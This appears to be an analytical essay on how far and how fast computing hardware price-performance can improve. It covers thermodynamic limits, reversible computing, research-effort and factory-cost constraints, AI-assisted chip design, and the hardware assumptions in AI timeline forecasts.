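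The starting point is an H100. Ho and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 in 2023 and assume the chip lasts five years. It performs about 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second and would use about $1,500 of electricity over that time at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Running at full speed, it therefore delivers about 10^19 FLOP per dollar. The ceiling is about 220 million times higher, so improvement could average at most 21 percent a year over a century.

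About 10 million of that factor comes from energy efficiency, and the remaining factor of 21 comes from no longer paying for the hardware, which can happen only once. For CMOS, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 8,500 times the H100's price-performance, or 9.5 percent a year over a century.

Starting from a newer chip changes little. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that a Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including electricity and the data center. At that cost, a dollar buys about 1.8×10^19 8-bit operations at peak speed, and the average annual improvement over the century under the Landauer limit falls to about 20 percent.

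If electricity cost a tenth as much, the highest possible average improvement over a century, starting from an H100, would rise only from 21 to 24 percent a year. For price-performance to double every year for a century under the same limit, a dollar would have to buy about 4×10^29 joules, as much energy as the sun radiates in 18 minutes.

### Computing without erasing

All of these ceilings apply only to computers that erase information. The main objection to treating the Landauer limit as the end of progress is that, in principle, computers don't have to erase information.

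An operation is logically reversible if its outputs determine its inputs. The standard example is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and enough Toffoli gates can perform any computation.

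The difficulty is what to do with the leftovers. Each gate keeps its inputs, so a long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results. Erasing them would cost as much as ordinary computing. Charles Bennett, also a physicist at IBM, found a way to clear them without erasing:

1. Run the calculation forward with reversible gates and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory, which is itself a reversible step.
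3. Run the calculation backward, so that each intermediate result returns to the blank state it started from.

At the end, the memory holds only the original input and the answer. This takes roughly twice the work and enough memory to hold the whole history at once. In 1989 Bennett reduced the memory needed by splitting the calculation into segments and clearing each one before the next required the space.

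*Slowing Computer Gains*, an earlier post by the economist Robin Hanson, describes the overhead as small, with extra processors and memory that grow only with the logarithm of the running time. Demaine and colleagues say such general methods need too much memory, because the requirement can grow to the square of the original amount. Both descriptions are right, because for the longest calculations that a given memory can support, the logarithm of the running time is about as large as the memory itself. For a more ordinary calculation of 10^15 steps, the logarithm is about 50, and a data center that needed 50 times as much memory would not save any money.

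Methods designed for one task do much better. Demaine and colleagues developed reversible versions of many standard algorithms, including one that finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network by repeatedly combining matrices. With n points, combining two matrices takes about n³ operations but produces only about n² numbers. Their partly reversible version erases only those n² numbers and takes no more time or memory than the usual one, to within a constant factor. For n = 10,000, that means about 10,000 times fewer erasures. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which has the same ratio of operations to results, so AI may suit partly reversible computing better than most software.

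### Slower switching for lower loss

Reversible logic saves no energy unless the circuit also stops wasting it when it switches. A conventional chip connects each transistor abruptly to the full supply voltage. Charging a capacitance C this way loses ½CV² as heat at any clock speed, and the charge then drains to ground.

An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually instead, then lowers it again so that the charge flows back into the supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss for a ramp of duration T through a resistance R as

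E = (RC/T) × CV²

If the ramp takes 10 times as long as RC, the circuit's natural charging time, the loss is a fifth of the conventional one, and at 100 times RC it is a fiftieth. Doubling the ramp time halves the energy lost per operation.

A real circuit leaks current for as long as the ramp lasts, so beyond some point a slower ramp wastes more energy than it saves. Each switch also loses a small amount of energy that doesn't depend on speed.

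Thornton's formula also shows why reversibility could be useful long before chips get near the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 per erased bit. When an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it has no path left to return the charge, so it loses the full switching energy. In CMOS, that energy is still about a million times the Landauer limit. A circuit therefore has to avoid erasing information to keep recovering energy.

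### Splitting the gains between hardware and energy

If slower machines use less energy per operation, the best speed is a question of cost. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, answers it with a short proof. Let p be the price of owning a processor for some period, s its speed, and q a constant that combines the price of energy with how much the processor loses at a given speed. Energy per operation is proportional to speed, so the energy bill for the period is q × s². The cost of one unit of computation is then

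cost = p/s + q × s

A faster machine spreads the cost of the hardware over more operations but loses more energy on each. The total cost per operation, p/s + qs, is lowest at a speed of s = √(p/q). Hardware and energy then each account for half the cost, which is 2√(pq).

That result explains why nobody is rushing to slow down AI chips. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London startup Vaire Computing, says in a FirstPrinciples article that twice as many chips running at half the clock speed can do the same work with half the power. At the prices Ho and colleagues cite, an H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Replacing one H100 with two at half speed would save $1,500 of electricity but add $30,000 for the second chip. This becomes attractive only when chips are far cheaper relative to power, or when a data center can't get more power at any price.

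The square root in the formula also slows progress. If hardware becomes 100 times cheaper and q stays the same, computation becomes only 10 times cheaper, because owners use part of the gain to run their machines more slowly. If hardware per dollar improves by 40 percent a year, computation per dollar improves by 18 percent a year. If energy loss at a given speed fell as quickly as hardware prices, computation would become cheaper as quickly as hardware.

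Hanson expected this change around 2035, when energy per gate operation would reach the thermodynamic minimum. That date now looks decades too early. If energy efficiency improves 40 percent a year, closing a millionfold gap would take until about 2067.

Hanson doubted that computing's gains would slow by more than a factor of four over the following half century. A fourfold slowdown would cut growth from 59 percent a year (a doubling every 18 months) to 12 percent, or from the present 40 percent to about 9 percent. Coyle and Hampton's figures for the first part of the forecast period, 2015 to 2022, show GPU price-performance rising 21 percent a year, which supports the forecast, and CPU price-performance rising only 3 percent a year, which contradicts it.

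In a favorable case, computation improves by 40 percent a year for 44 years, which uses up Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude of Landauer headroom. Suppose reversible machines then take over and hardware keeps getting cheaper at the same pace. Under Hanson's formula, the overall gain drops to 18 percent a year. The average over the century is about 28 percent a year.

At the fast test rate, with hardware doubling every year throughout the century, the overall gain would be 100 percent a year for 22 years and 41 percent for the other 78, an average of 52 percent. To average 100 percent on reversible machines, p and q would both have to halve every year, so that their product fell by a factor of about 10^60. No known physical law forbids this outright, but transistors are already only tens of atoms across, and nobody has proposed a way to make processors 10^30 times cheaper.

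### Chips that recover energy

The evidence that this works in practice is recent and modest. In August 2025, Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which combines reversible logic with an on-chip resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

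Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 MHz. A factor of 1.41 corresponds to 29 percent less energy, which agrees with the other report. The array does no computing, so its higher factor shows that the resonator worked better than the logic it powered.

Ice River uses 22-nanometer technology, several generations behind the best chips, and Vaire put most of its effort into the resonator. According to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, the logic was deliberately simple, and the second chip is meant to compete with ordinary ones on performance, power and area. Even so, a factor of 1.41 spread over a century comes to 0.34 percent a year.

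Simulations of newer technology are more promising. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) compares one family of adiabatic gates with ordinary CMOS on a 16-nanometer process. The adiabatic gates used as little as about a fifth of the energy, but only at reduced frequencies and higher supply voltages. The largest circuits in the study were a 2-bit multiplier and a 4-bit comparator, which are far simpler than an AI chip.

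Critics have several reasons to doubt that the savings will survive in a full-size machine:

- Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, as Thornton notes.
- They also need a power supply that rises and falls in several precisely timed phases. If that supply is inefficient, the energy the logic saves is lost there instead.
- An ordinary gate uses energy mainly when its output changes. An adiabatic gate charges and discharges on every cycle, so a circuit that is often idle gains much less.
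- Markov points out that wires and the amplifiers along them use 30 to 60 percent of a chip's energy, and reversible gates do nothing about those.

Markov's objection is the weakest of these, because an adiabatic supply can recover the charge on a wire just as it recovers the charge on a gate. The need for twice as much hardware is a stronger objection. The hardware for an AI chip already costs about ten times as much as its electricity, so doubling it would cost far more than the energy saved is worth. Thornton expects adiabatic logic to suit repetitive arithmetic in accelerators, with ordinary logic handling control, and thinks an adiabatic general-purpose processor is unlikely.

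Reversible logic also has a discouraging history. A US government advisory group recommended it in 1984, and DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programs that have since built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything large enough to sell. DeBenedictis blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between cycles, because ordinary coils have too much resistance and lose energy that the logic has saved.

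The proposed remedy is a superconducting inductor, which has almost no resistance and stores more energy in a given area. DeBenedictis calculates that a single layer of such inductors could power the small chips that control quantum computers, which already operate near absolute zero. Converting Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

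## Research effort, factory costs and AI-designed chips

Physics limits how far chips can improve, but the pace depends largely on how much research companies pay for. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years by increasing its research effort about 18-fold. If the same relationship between effort and progress holds and effort stops growing now, progress would slow gradually and average about 11 percent a year over the next century. Doubling every year for a century would take about two million times today's research effort, which only AI could plausibly supply.

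### What Moore's law cost

Many economic models assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a fixed percentage each year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this assumption on chips, crops, medicine and whole companies in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). For each, they divided the yearly rate of improvement by the research effort behind it and called the result research productivity.

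For chips, they treated improvement as a steady doubling of transistor counts every two years. They give this as 35 percent a year, a logarithmic rate equivalent to an ordinary annual gain of 41 percent.

To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world, then divided the total by the average income of college-educated American men. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The method also allows for a decline in talent as a field expands, because less able recruits earn less and add less to the total.

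By this measure, research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year, or 18-fold over 43 years. Transistor counts grew no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning, so each researcher ended up contributing about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, which means research productivity halved about every ten years.

The size of the increase depends on which research counts. Companies such as IBM and Samsung worked on many things besides processors, and even at Intel the share of patents that covered semiconductors fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Bloom and colleagues found an 8-fold rise in effort when they used patents to exclude unrelated work at every company, and a 26-fold rise by their broadest measure. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but Intel was a startup in 1971 and did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so its growth is a poor measure of the industry's.

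Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the comparison treats steps of very different sizes as equal. By its figures, chips had become 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined. It is hardly surprising that such a step needs 25 times as many researchers. Researchers have become vastly more productive in absolute terms, but a forecast of yearly percentage gains depends on how much research each percentage gain takes, and that amount has risen.

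### One equation for fast and slow rates

Bloom and colleagues summarize the pattern in an equation. If A is the level of the technology and S is research effort, then

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. For A to grow at a constant rate, research effort S has to grow as fast as A^β. So β is the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of A, which for chips is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

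A β of 0.2 means that each doubling of the technology makes research about 15 percent harder, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. To keep up the pace, research effort has to double once for every five of these doublings.

The equation describes transistor counts, so applying it to hardware efficiency assumes that efficiency responds to research in the same way. The starting rate of 41 percent is at least close to recent trends in efficiency. The results for different paths of research effort follow.

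| Research effort | Effort after 100 years (now = 1) | Annual gain after 100 years | Century average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 2% a year | 0.13 | 1.2% | 7% |
| Stays constant | 1 | 4.5% | 11% |
| Rises 2% a year | 7 | 12% | 17% |
| Rises 7% a year | about 1,000 | 41% | 41% |
| Doubles at once, then rises 15% a year | about 2 million | 100% | 100% |

If effort grows 2 percent a year, progress eventually settles at 2/0.2, or about 10 percent a year. The century average is higher because progress starts at 41 percent and takes decades to slow down.

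With constant effort, the equation has a simple solution. If g is the starting logarithmic rate and t is time in years, then

A = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

With β = 0.2, g = 0.35 and t = 100, the bracket equals 8, and 8^5 is about 33,000, an average gain of 11 percent a year. The annual gain would drop to 23 percent after ten years, 14 percent after 25 years and 8 percent after 50 years. With the industry's 8-fold or 26-fold increase in effort instead of the 18-fold one, the century average stays between 10 and 14 percent.

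Doubling efficiency every year for a century would require research effort to double 20 times. That is a factor of about a million, or growth of 15 percent a year (14 percent as a logarithmic rate). Effort would also have to double at the start to raise annual progress from 41 to 100 percent. A field with 10,000 researchers today would therefore need 20 billion by the end of the century.

Without AI, the constant-effort case is probably the best guide to an industry that has stopped outgrowing the economy. If chip research stays a fixed share of the economy, its budget grows as fast as total output. But in the long run wages rise about as fast as output per person, so the number of researchers the budget can pay for grows only about as fast as the population.

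This result is more hopeful than the one from Wright's law with b = 0.5, where 2 percent growth in spending yields only 2 percent growth in efficiency. The results differ because Wright's law bases progress on production, which has grown much faster than research.

### How the slow rate could still be right

The estimate of β for chips is unusually low. Bloom and colleagues found much higher values in other fields, and the next table shows how chip progress would change if β rose to those levels, assuming constant research effort and the same starting rate of 41 percent.

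| Source of the estimate | β | Effort needed after each doubling to keep the same pace | Century average for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 1.15× | 11% |
| Sales of US companies | 1.1 | 2.1× | 3.4% |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 11× | 1.4% |
| Corn yields, lower estimate | 4.5 | 23× | 1.1% |

A century average of 2 percent would require a β of about 2.2, eleven times the estimate for Moore's law. β could be that high, because it may rise as transistors approach the size of atoms. Bloom and colleagues assumed a steady pace through 2014, although efficiency gains had slowed before then. If effort kept growing by 6.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, Coyle and Hampton's price data imply a ratio of effort growth to progress of about 0.36 for GPUs and 2.3 for CPUs. The CPU figure exaggerates the difficulty, since much of the research had moved to other chips.

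Research effort may also have grown more slowly than before. ICLE's *From Moore’s Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from a US law and economics center, reports that American chip companies raised their combined research and capital spending from $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024. That is 6.4 percent a year before adjusting for wage growth. If wages rose 3 percent a year, effort grew only about half as fast as in the earlier period, and a β of 0.2 would then predict progress of about 18 percent a year. GPUs achieved close to that, 21 percent a year, so research need not have become harder than the equation already assumes. However, the spending figures leave out TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, which took over much of the most advanced manufacturing during this period.

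### If chip spending stops growing

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding can't sustain the present growth in training computation beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Nesov expected growth to fall from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, the rate at which computation gets cheaper.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, doubted that even the 1.4-fold rate would continue. If spending on chips levels off, companies such as Nvidia will stop increasing their research budgets. He suggested that this would make "hardware efficiency gains drop to near zero".

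The research equation supports Todd's premise but not the size of the effect. If research effort stopped growing, efficiency would still improve about 80-fold over the next 20 years, or 24 percent a year. The old trend of 1.4-fold a year would produce about 840-fold, so extending it while assuming flat spending would overestimate the total by a factor of about ten. For the yearly gain to fall to 2 percent within a decade, β would have to be about 4.8, which is in the range for corn.

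A fall in spending would be worse than a plateau. In the equation, if companies halved their research effort, the annual gain would immediately drop from 41 to 19 percent. In practice, the drop would take longer to appear, because today's research shapes chips that go on sale years later.

Nesov replied that the 1.4-fold rate was only a starting point to adjust. Price-performance had kept improving after growth in transistor counts slowed, and people had always found it hard to predict what would sustain further improvement. Nesov also thought that chip spending would probably keep growing somewhat as more people adopted AI, and that the heavy spending of 2022 to 2030 had yet to have its full effect on efficiency.

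Another participant in the discussion said that transistor density had recently been improving by about 25 percent a year and Nvidia's designs by about 10 percent, which together made each square millimeter of chip about 35 percent faster each year. Todd answered that the gains in density depended on exponentially rising investment, though sales of phones and other products might pay for some of it.

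Nesov was also wary of forecasts that exclude supposedly one-time gains, because Moore's law is probably made up of many such gains. This is a fair warning about any list of improvements that are about to run out. But each new gain has taken more research to find than the last, and Todd's objection is about this growing effort. Nesov's anchor is reasonable for the 2030s, when the results of the present boom will still be arriving, but much less reasonable for the second half of the century.

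### The rising cost of factories

Besides research, each new generation of chips needs a more expensive factory. Gordon Moore described this as a second law and credited it to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. As Conversable Economist (2025) states it, Rock's law is that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises 19 percent a year.

A chip factory cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and $10 billion to $20 billion or more by 2025, according to ICLE. Much of the money goes on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The most advanced models in regular production use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, gives a starting price of $180 million for an ordinary EUV machine and $400 million for its successor. A later model could cost $1 billion.

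Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, cannot hold indefinitely. TSMC opened a factory in 2020 that cost about $17 billion, when world output was about $85 trillion, or 5,000 times as much. If factory costs keep doubling every four years and the world economy doubles every 25, a single factory would cost 1 percent of annual world output by the late 2040s and all of it by around 2080. Growth in factory costs would therefore have to slow long before 2080.

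The rising cost of factories is a serious argument for slow progress. For factories to remain a constant share of the economy, their cost would have to double every 25 years instead of every four. If hardware efficiency slowed in proportion, its doubling time would rise from 3.5 years to about 22, and it would improve by 3.2 percent a year.

The usual reply is that each factory also produces much more, so chip costs rise far less than factory costs. Spending on factories has roughly kept pace with sales. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC has held capital spending at around 30 percent of revenue for three years, even as its 2026 budget approaches $56 billion.

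However, a company can't build a hundredth of a factory. If the best factory costs more than sales can cover, chipmakers have to build a smaller one, which usually has much higher costs per chip. Some equipment can't shrink at all. An EUV machine, for example, makes its light by vaporizing droplets of tin with a laser, and a laser too weak to vaporize them produces no useful light.

Chipmakers can also decline to buy the most expensive equipment. TSMC plans to keep using its current type of EUV machine through at least 2029, partly because the successor costs more than twice as much. Factory costs may also already be rising more slowly than Rock's law predicts. ICLE puts the cost of a leading factory in the early 2000s in the low billions. An increase from $3 billion in 2002 to $20 billion in 2025 means costs doubled about every eight years, which would delay the crossing point from 2080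 to around 2165. Newer projects suggest faster growth. Terafab, a plant that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas, would cost $55 billion in its first phases and up to $119 billion in all, though it would be an unusually large site.

For now, factories cost little compared with what customers pay for AI hardware, as *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes. Buyers spent enough on AI chips in 2025 to pay for roughly ten factories at $20 billion each.

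The longer-term limit is the industry's share of the economy. LaPedus reports worldwide chip sales of $299 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 79 percent in a year, partly because of a surge in the memory market. Four quarters at that level would equal about 1 percent of world output. If the industry's share rose tenfold over 30 years, research effort rose with it, and both then leveled off, the research equation would give an average improvement of about 22 percent a year over the century. That is above the 16 percent a year that Forethought's estimate of the Landauer limit allows for energy efficiency, so physical limits would probably stop progress first.

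### AI as the research workforce

People can't increase research effort two-million-fold, but AI systems might. Forethought describes a chip technology feedback loop, in which AI designs better chips and those chips run more or better AI. The loop covers the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Forethought treats making more chips as a separate loop, because that adds hardware without improving the technology.

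According to the research equation, progress would speed up if AI did all the research on a fixed budget. Each time chips doubled in price-performance, the same money would buy twice as much AI research, while the research would become only 15 percent harder. Starting from improvement of 41 percent a year, the equation gives infinite efficiency in less than four years.

That result is impossible, and it comes from treating AI effort as the only input. Chip research also needs test wafers, measurements and time in a factory. Suppose research output is proportional to (AI effort)^a × (experiments)^(1−a), and the capacity for experiments stays fixed. Progress then speeds up only if a is greater than β, which is about 0.2. This threshold is low enough that progress could speed up even if experiments mattered more than AI effort.

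Even this version is optimistic, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In practice, engineers have to wait to find out whether a process works. If a generation of chips takes two years, half for design and analysis and half for fabrication and testing, infinitely fast thinking could only halve the cycle. If each generation still brought the same gain, doubling every two years would become doubling every year. This is the most concrete route to the 100 percent test rate, although CMOS could sustain that pace for only about eight years.

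Bloom and colleagues also caution that when a field expands its research suddenly, people may duplicate one another's work, so twice as many researchers may produce fewer than twice as many ideas. A million copies of one AI system might be especially prone to this, unless they coordinated better than competing companies do.

Factories add a longer delay. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that a new factory now takes one to two years to build, and that some technologies may not advance faster until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments. It predicts that automation will speed up thinking before it speeds up physical work. AI could also speed up factory construction, but that depends on robots and a wider acceleration of the economy.

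### What AI has done for chip design so far

AI already helps design chips. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, reports that AI is cutting the usual design cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, which OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom developed to run AI models. The chip's design was ready for manufacture in about nine months. The comparison suggests that AI sped up the work, but nobody designed the same chip without AI, so we can't tell how much time it saved.

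Vendors have published figures on how much time AI saves in chip design. Synopsys, which makes chip design software, worked with AMD to develop a system of AI agents that finds and fixes design errors. The system shortened debugging by 25 to 40 percent in early evaluations, according to iFeng's *开发周期缩短40%！新思科技联手AMD、微软* (2026). If debugging took half of a project's schedule, a 40 percent saving would shorten the whole project by 20 percent. The startup Cognichip claims that its AI-assisted program cuts design times from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

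Designing chips faster improves them only once. Cutting the design cycle from 18–24 months to nine would let a chip use ideas and manufacturing methods that are 9 to 15 months newer. If chips improve 40 percent a year, this would make the chip 30 to 50 percent better than it would otherwise have been. Spread over a century, a 50 percent gain adds only 0.4 percent a year. To raise the yearly rate for longer, AI has to find better designs or help engineers learn more from each generation. Synopsys also reported that a second AI system improved the quality of finished designs, but iFeng gives no figure for the improvement.

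Faster progress in design would not speed up progress in manufacturing either. In the breakdown from the discussion with Nesov, density contributes 25 percent a year and design 10 percent. If AI tripled the pace of design progress and density improved as before, each square millimeter of chip would become about 66 percent faster every year, which is a large increase but still well short of doubling.

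Lack of data may also hold AI back. Huxiu reports that most real chip designs stay inside the companies that made them, so AI developers have few good examples to train on. Startups that design their own chips have particular trouble getting this data, because chip companies see them as competitors. The incentive to solve the problem is large, since the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on design labor.

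The strongest claims about AI speeding up research mostly concern software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes an estimate by Forethought's Tom Davidson that automated research would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one. The estimate is for a feedback loop in algorithms, which developers can test on chips they already own. Adding it to a forecast of hardware efficiency would count software progress as better chips. Speedups from AI writing faster programs for existing processors are also software progress.

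## The rates that AI forecasts have assumed

Several prominent AI forecasts since 2020 have assumed that hardware will improve by 18 to 36 percent a year. Measurements of AI chips up to 2026 fit the upper part of that range better. The choice of rate has mattered less than one might expect, because spending has grown, and software has improved, much faster than hardware.

### Cotra's biological anchors

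In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when AI could become transformative, meaning that its effect would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, so she first estimated it using six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a person's brain performs during childhood, and another was all the computation performed over the course of evolution from the first animals with neurons to humans. She combined the anchors into a probability distribution that ranged from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

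Three more forecasts turned this distribution into dates. In Cotra's model, a developer can afford the training run in the first year when

budget × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ FLOP required in 2020

The model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the report.

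For hardware, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 32 percent more computation each year, and that the price would level off after falling by a factor of about a million. That fall would take 50 years. If nothing improved afterward, the gain would average 15 percent a year over the century.

In Cotra's model, improvement stops at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. With electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, CMOS chips could reach only about 8.5×10^22 per dollar on 8-bit numbers, even if the hardware were free. Her forecast therefore requires a successor to CMOS, or much cheaper power, by the 2070s.

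Matthew Barnett quotes Cotra's reasons for the rate in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Between 2008 and 2018 the price of computation had halved only every three to four years, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns. But the faster trend before then had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so she didn't want to base a forecast of several decades on ten slow years. Nvidia's A100 had also just improved on the V100 by enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

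Cotra expected some improvement to come from chips designed for AI. She estimated that moving data accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a GPU, and that chips that kept data closer to where the arithmetic is done might cut the total cost by a factor of three. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could add another factor of two. Together, these gains would equal about six and a half years of progress at her assumed rate.

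Cotra also warned readers not to trust these numbers much. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) collects her warnings. She had not read the chip industry's technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts, and she called her hardware figures the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" in her report. She found them plausible until about 2040 and "substantially more murky and likely incorrect" after that.

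In 2022 Cotra found that her starting price was wrong too. She had based it on renting a V100, but the A100 was two to three times as powerful. Large companies paid a third to a half of the usual rent, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections lower the starting price by a factor of roughly nine, as much as hardware would gain in eight years at 32 percent a year.

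### Barnett's objection

Barnett expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, a gain of 19 to 26 percent a year, or to fall even more slowly as chips approached physical limits. After a decade of slow progress, Barnett thought engineers were unlikely to suddenly find a way to improve hardware much faster, and gave about a 20 percent chance that progress would speed up over the next 20 years and keep that pace for another 30. That left about an 80 percent chance that the report's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

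Over 50 years, computation becomes a million times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years, about 100,000 times cheaper if it halves every three years, and about 6,000 times cheaper if it halves every four. The most demanding anchors become affordable this century largely because of the faster rate.

Barnett's main complaint, however, was that Cotra had entered the rates for hardware, algorithms and spending as single numbers, so her uncertainty about them had no effect on the spread of final dates. One reply was that adding this uncertainty would make very early dates more likely as well as very late ones.

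Readers also questioned whether the general price of computation was the right measure. One commenter suggested that specialized chips, better networking and shorter number formats could make the cost of large AI training runs fall faster than that price, but expected the effect to last perhaps ten years. Another reply gave the example of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models. The links between chips had been the bottleneck in training one of its models, so better links could have sped up the work without any increase in peak FLOP/s.

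For AI chips, later evidence favors Cotra and these replies. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years, the same as Cotra's rate. It rose 26 percent a year for the top GPUs (doubling every 2.95 years) and 40 percent a year for those typically used in AI research (doubling every 2.07 years). Since 2023 the gain has been 49 percent a year in bit-operations, and comparisons that fix the number format give 27 to 43 percent.

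Barnett was closer to right about ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton found that CPU price-performance rose only 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. The disagreement covers 50 years, so a few years of fast improvement in AI chips can't settle it.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. They worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. Their forecasts included the lowest retail price of a gigaFLOP/s (10^9 FLOP/s) in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

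The median superforecaster's answers imply that the price will halve every 4.1 years, a gain of 18 percent a year. Teams that expected slow progress cited the slowdown since 2010, physical limits and the risk of war over Taiwan. The wording also mattered, because the question asked about any widely used processor, whereas Cotra had included improvements specific to AI.

The tournament happened to cover the other inputs to Cotra's model as well, except for the amount of computation required.

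| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8×10^18 (2025) | 7×10^17 (2024) |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 32% a year | 18% a year |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Growth in that cost | 32% a year | 8.6% a year |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

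When the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into the model, its median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46 percent to 20 percent.

Forecasts of spending caused more of this 40-year shift than forecasts of hardware did. By 2050 a dollar would buy about 70 times less computation on the superforecasters' numbers than on Cotra's. The largest training run would cost about $300 million on their numbers and about $1 trillion on Cotra's, or perhaps half that after her cap of 1 percent of GDP. The budgets differ by a factor of well over 1,000, which is about two-thirds of the combined gap in hardware and spending, measured in orders of magnitude. The superforecasters also assumed faster algorithmic progress, which made up for some of this gap.

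The 2090 date also doesn't match what the participants believed. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35 percent. The survey defined transformative AI as a year of more than 15 percent growth in world output.

The tournament's near-term forecasts soon proved wrong. By 2023, computation per dollar was already above the superforecasters' 90 percent range for 2024, and the largest training run had cost more than $35 million. Some participants had relied on outdated data and predicted future prices higher than current ones.

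An H100 bought for $30,000 and used at full speed for five years delivers about 5×10^18 16-bit operations per dollar, or half that at the 50 percent utilization Cotra assumed. Her revised figure of 3.8×10^18 for 2025 is within a factor of two of both values. The superforecasters' figure is too low by a factor of four to seven.

Their forecast of spending has been less accurate. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $35 million budget would pass the $300 million that the forecast implies for 2050 in less than two years.

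### Pessimistic ceilings

Even strong skeptics of early AI have allowed for fairly fast hardware progress. In a 2023 essay, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at less than 1 percent. Their pessimistic ceiling for hardware was an improvement of two orders of magnitude in 15 years, or 36 percent a year. Cotra's rate would produce only a 64-fold gain in the same time, though a ceiling isn't a central forecast. Hanson was much more pessimistic about hardware, forecasting a fourfold slowdown to around 10 percent a year.

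Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a projection from 2022, put the end of progress much sooner. It used data on 1,948 GPUs and found that two features explained almost all the growth in their speed: the size of the transistors and the number of cores. Epoch then extended both trends until each met a limit:

1. Transistors stop shrinking at a size somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nanometers. The median date for this was 2030.
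2. Designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores are too small to perform well. The median date for this was 2033.

The projected line is flat after the second limit. Epoch expected GPUs to reach that limit between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers.

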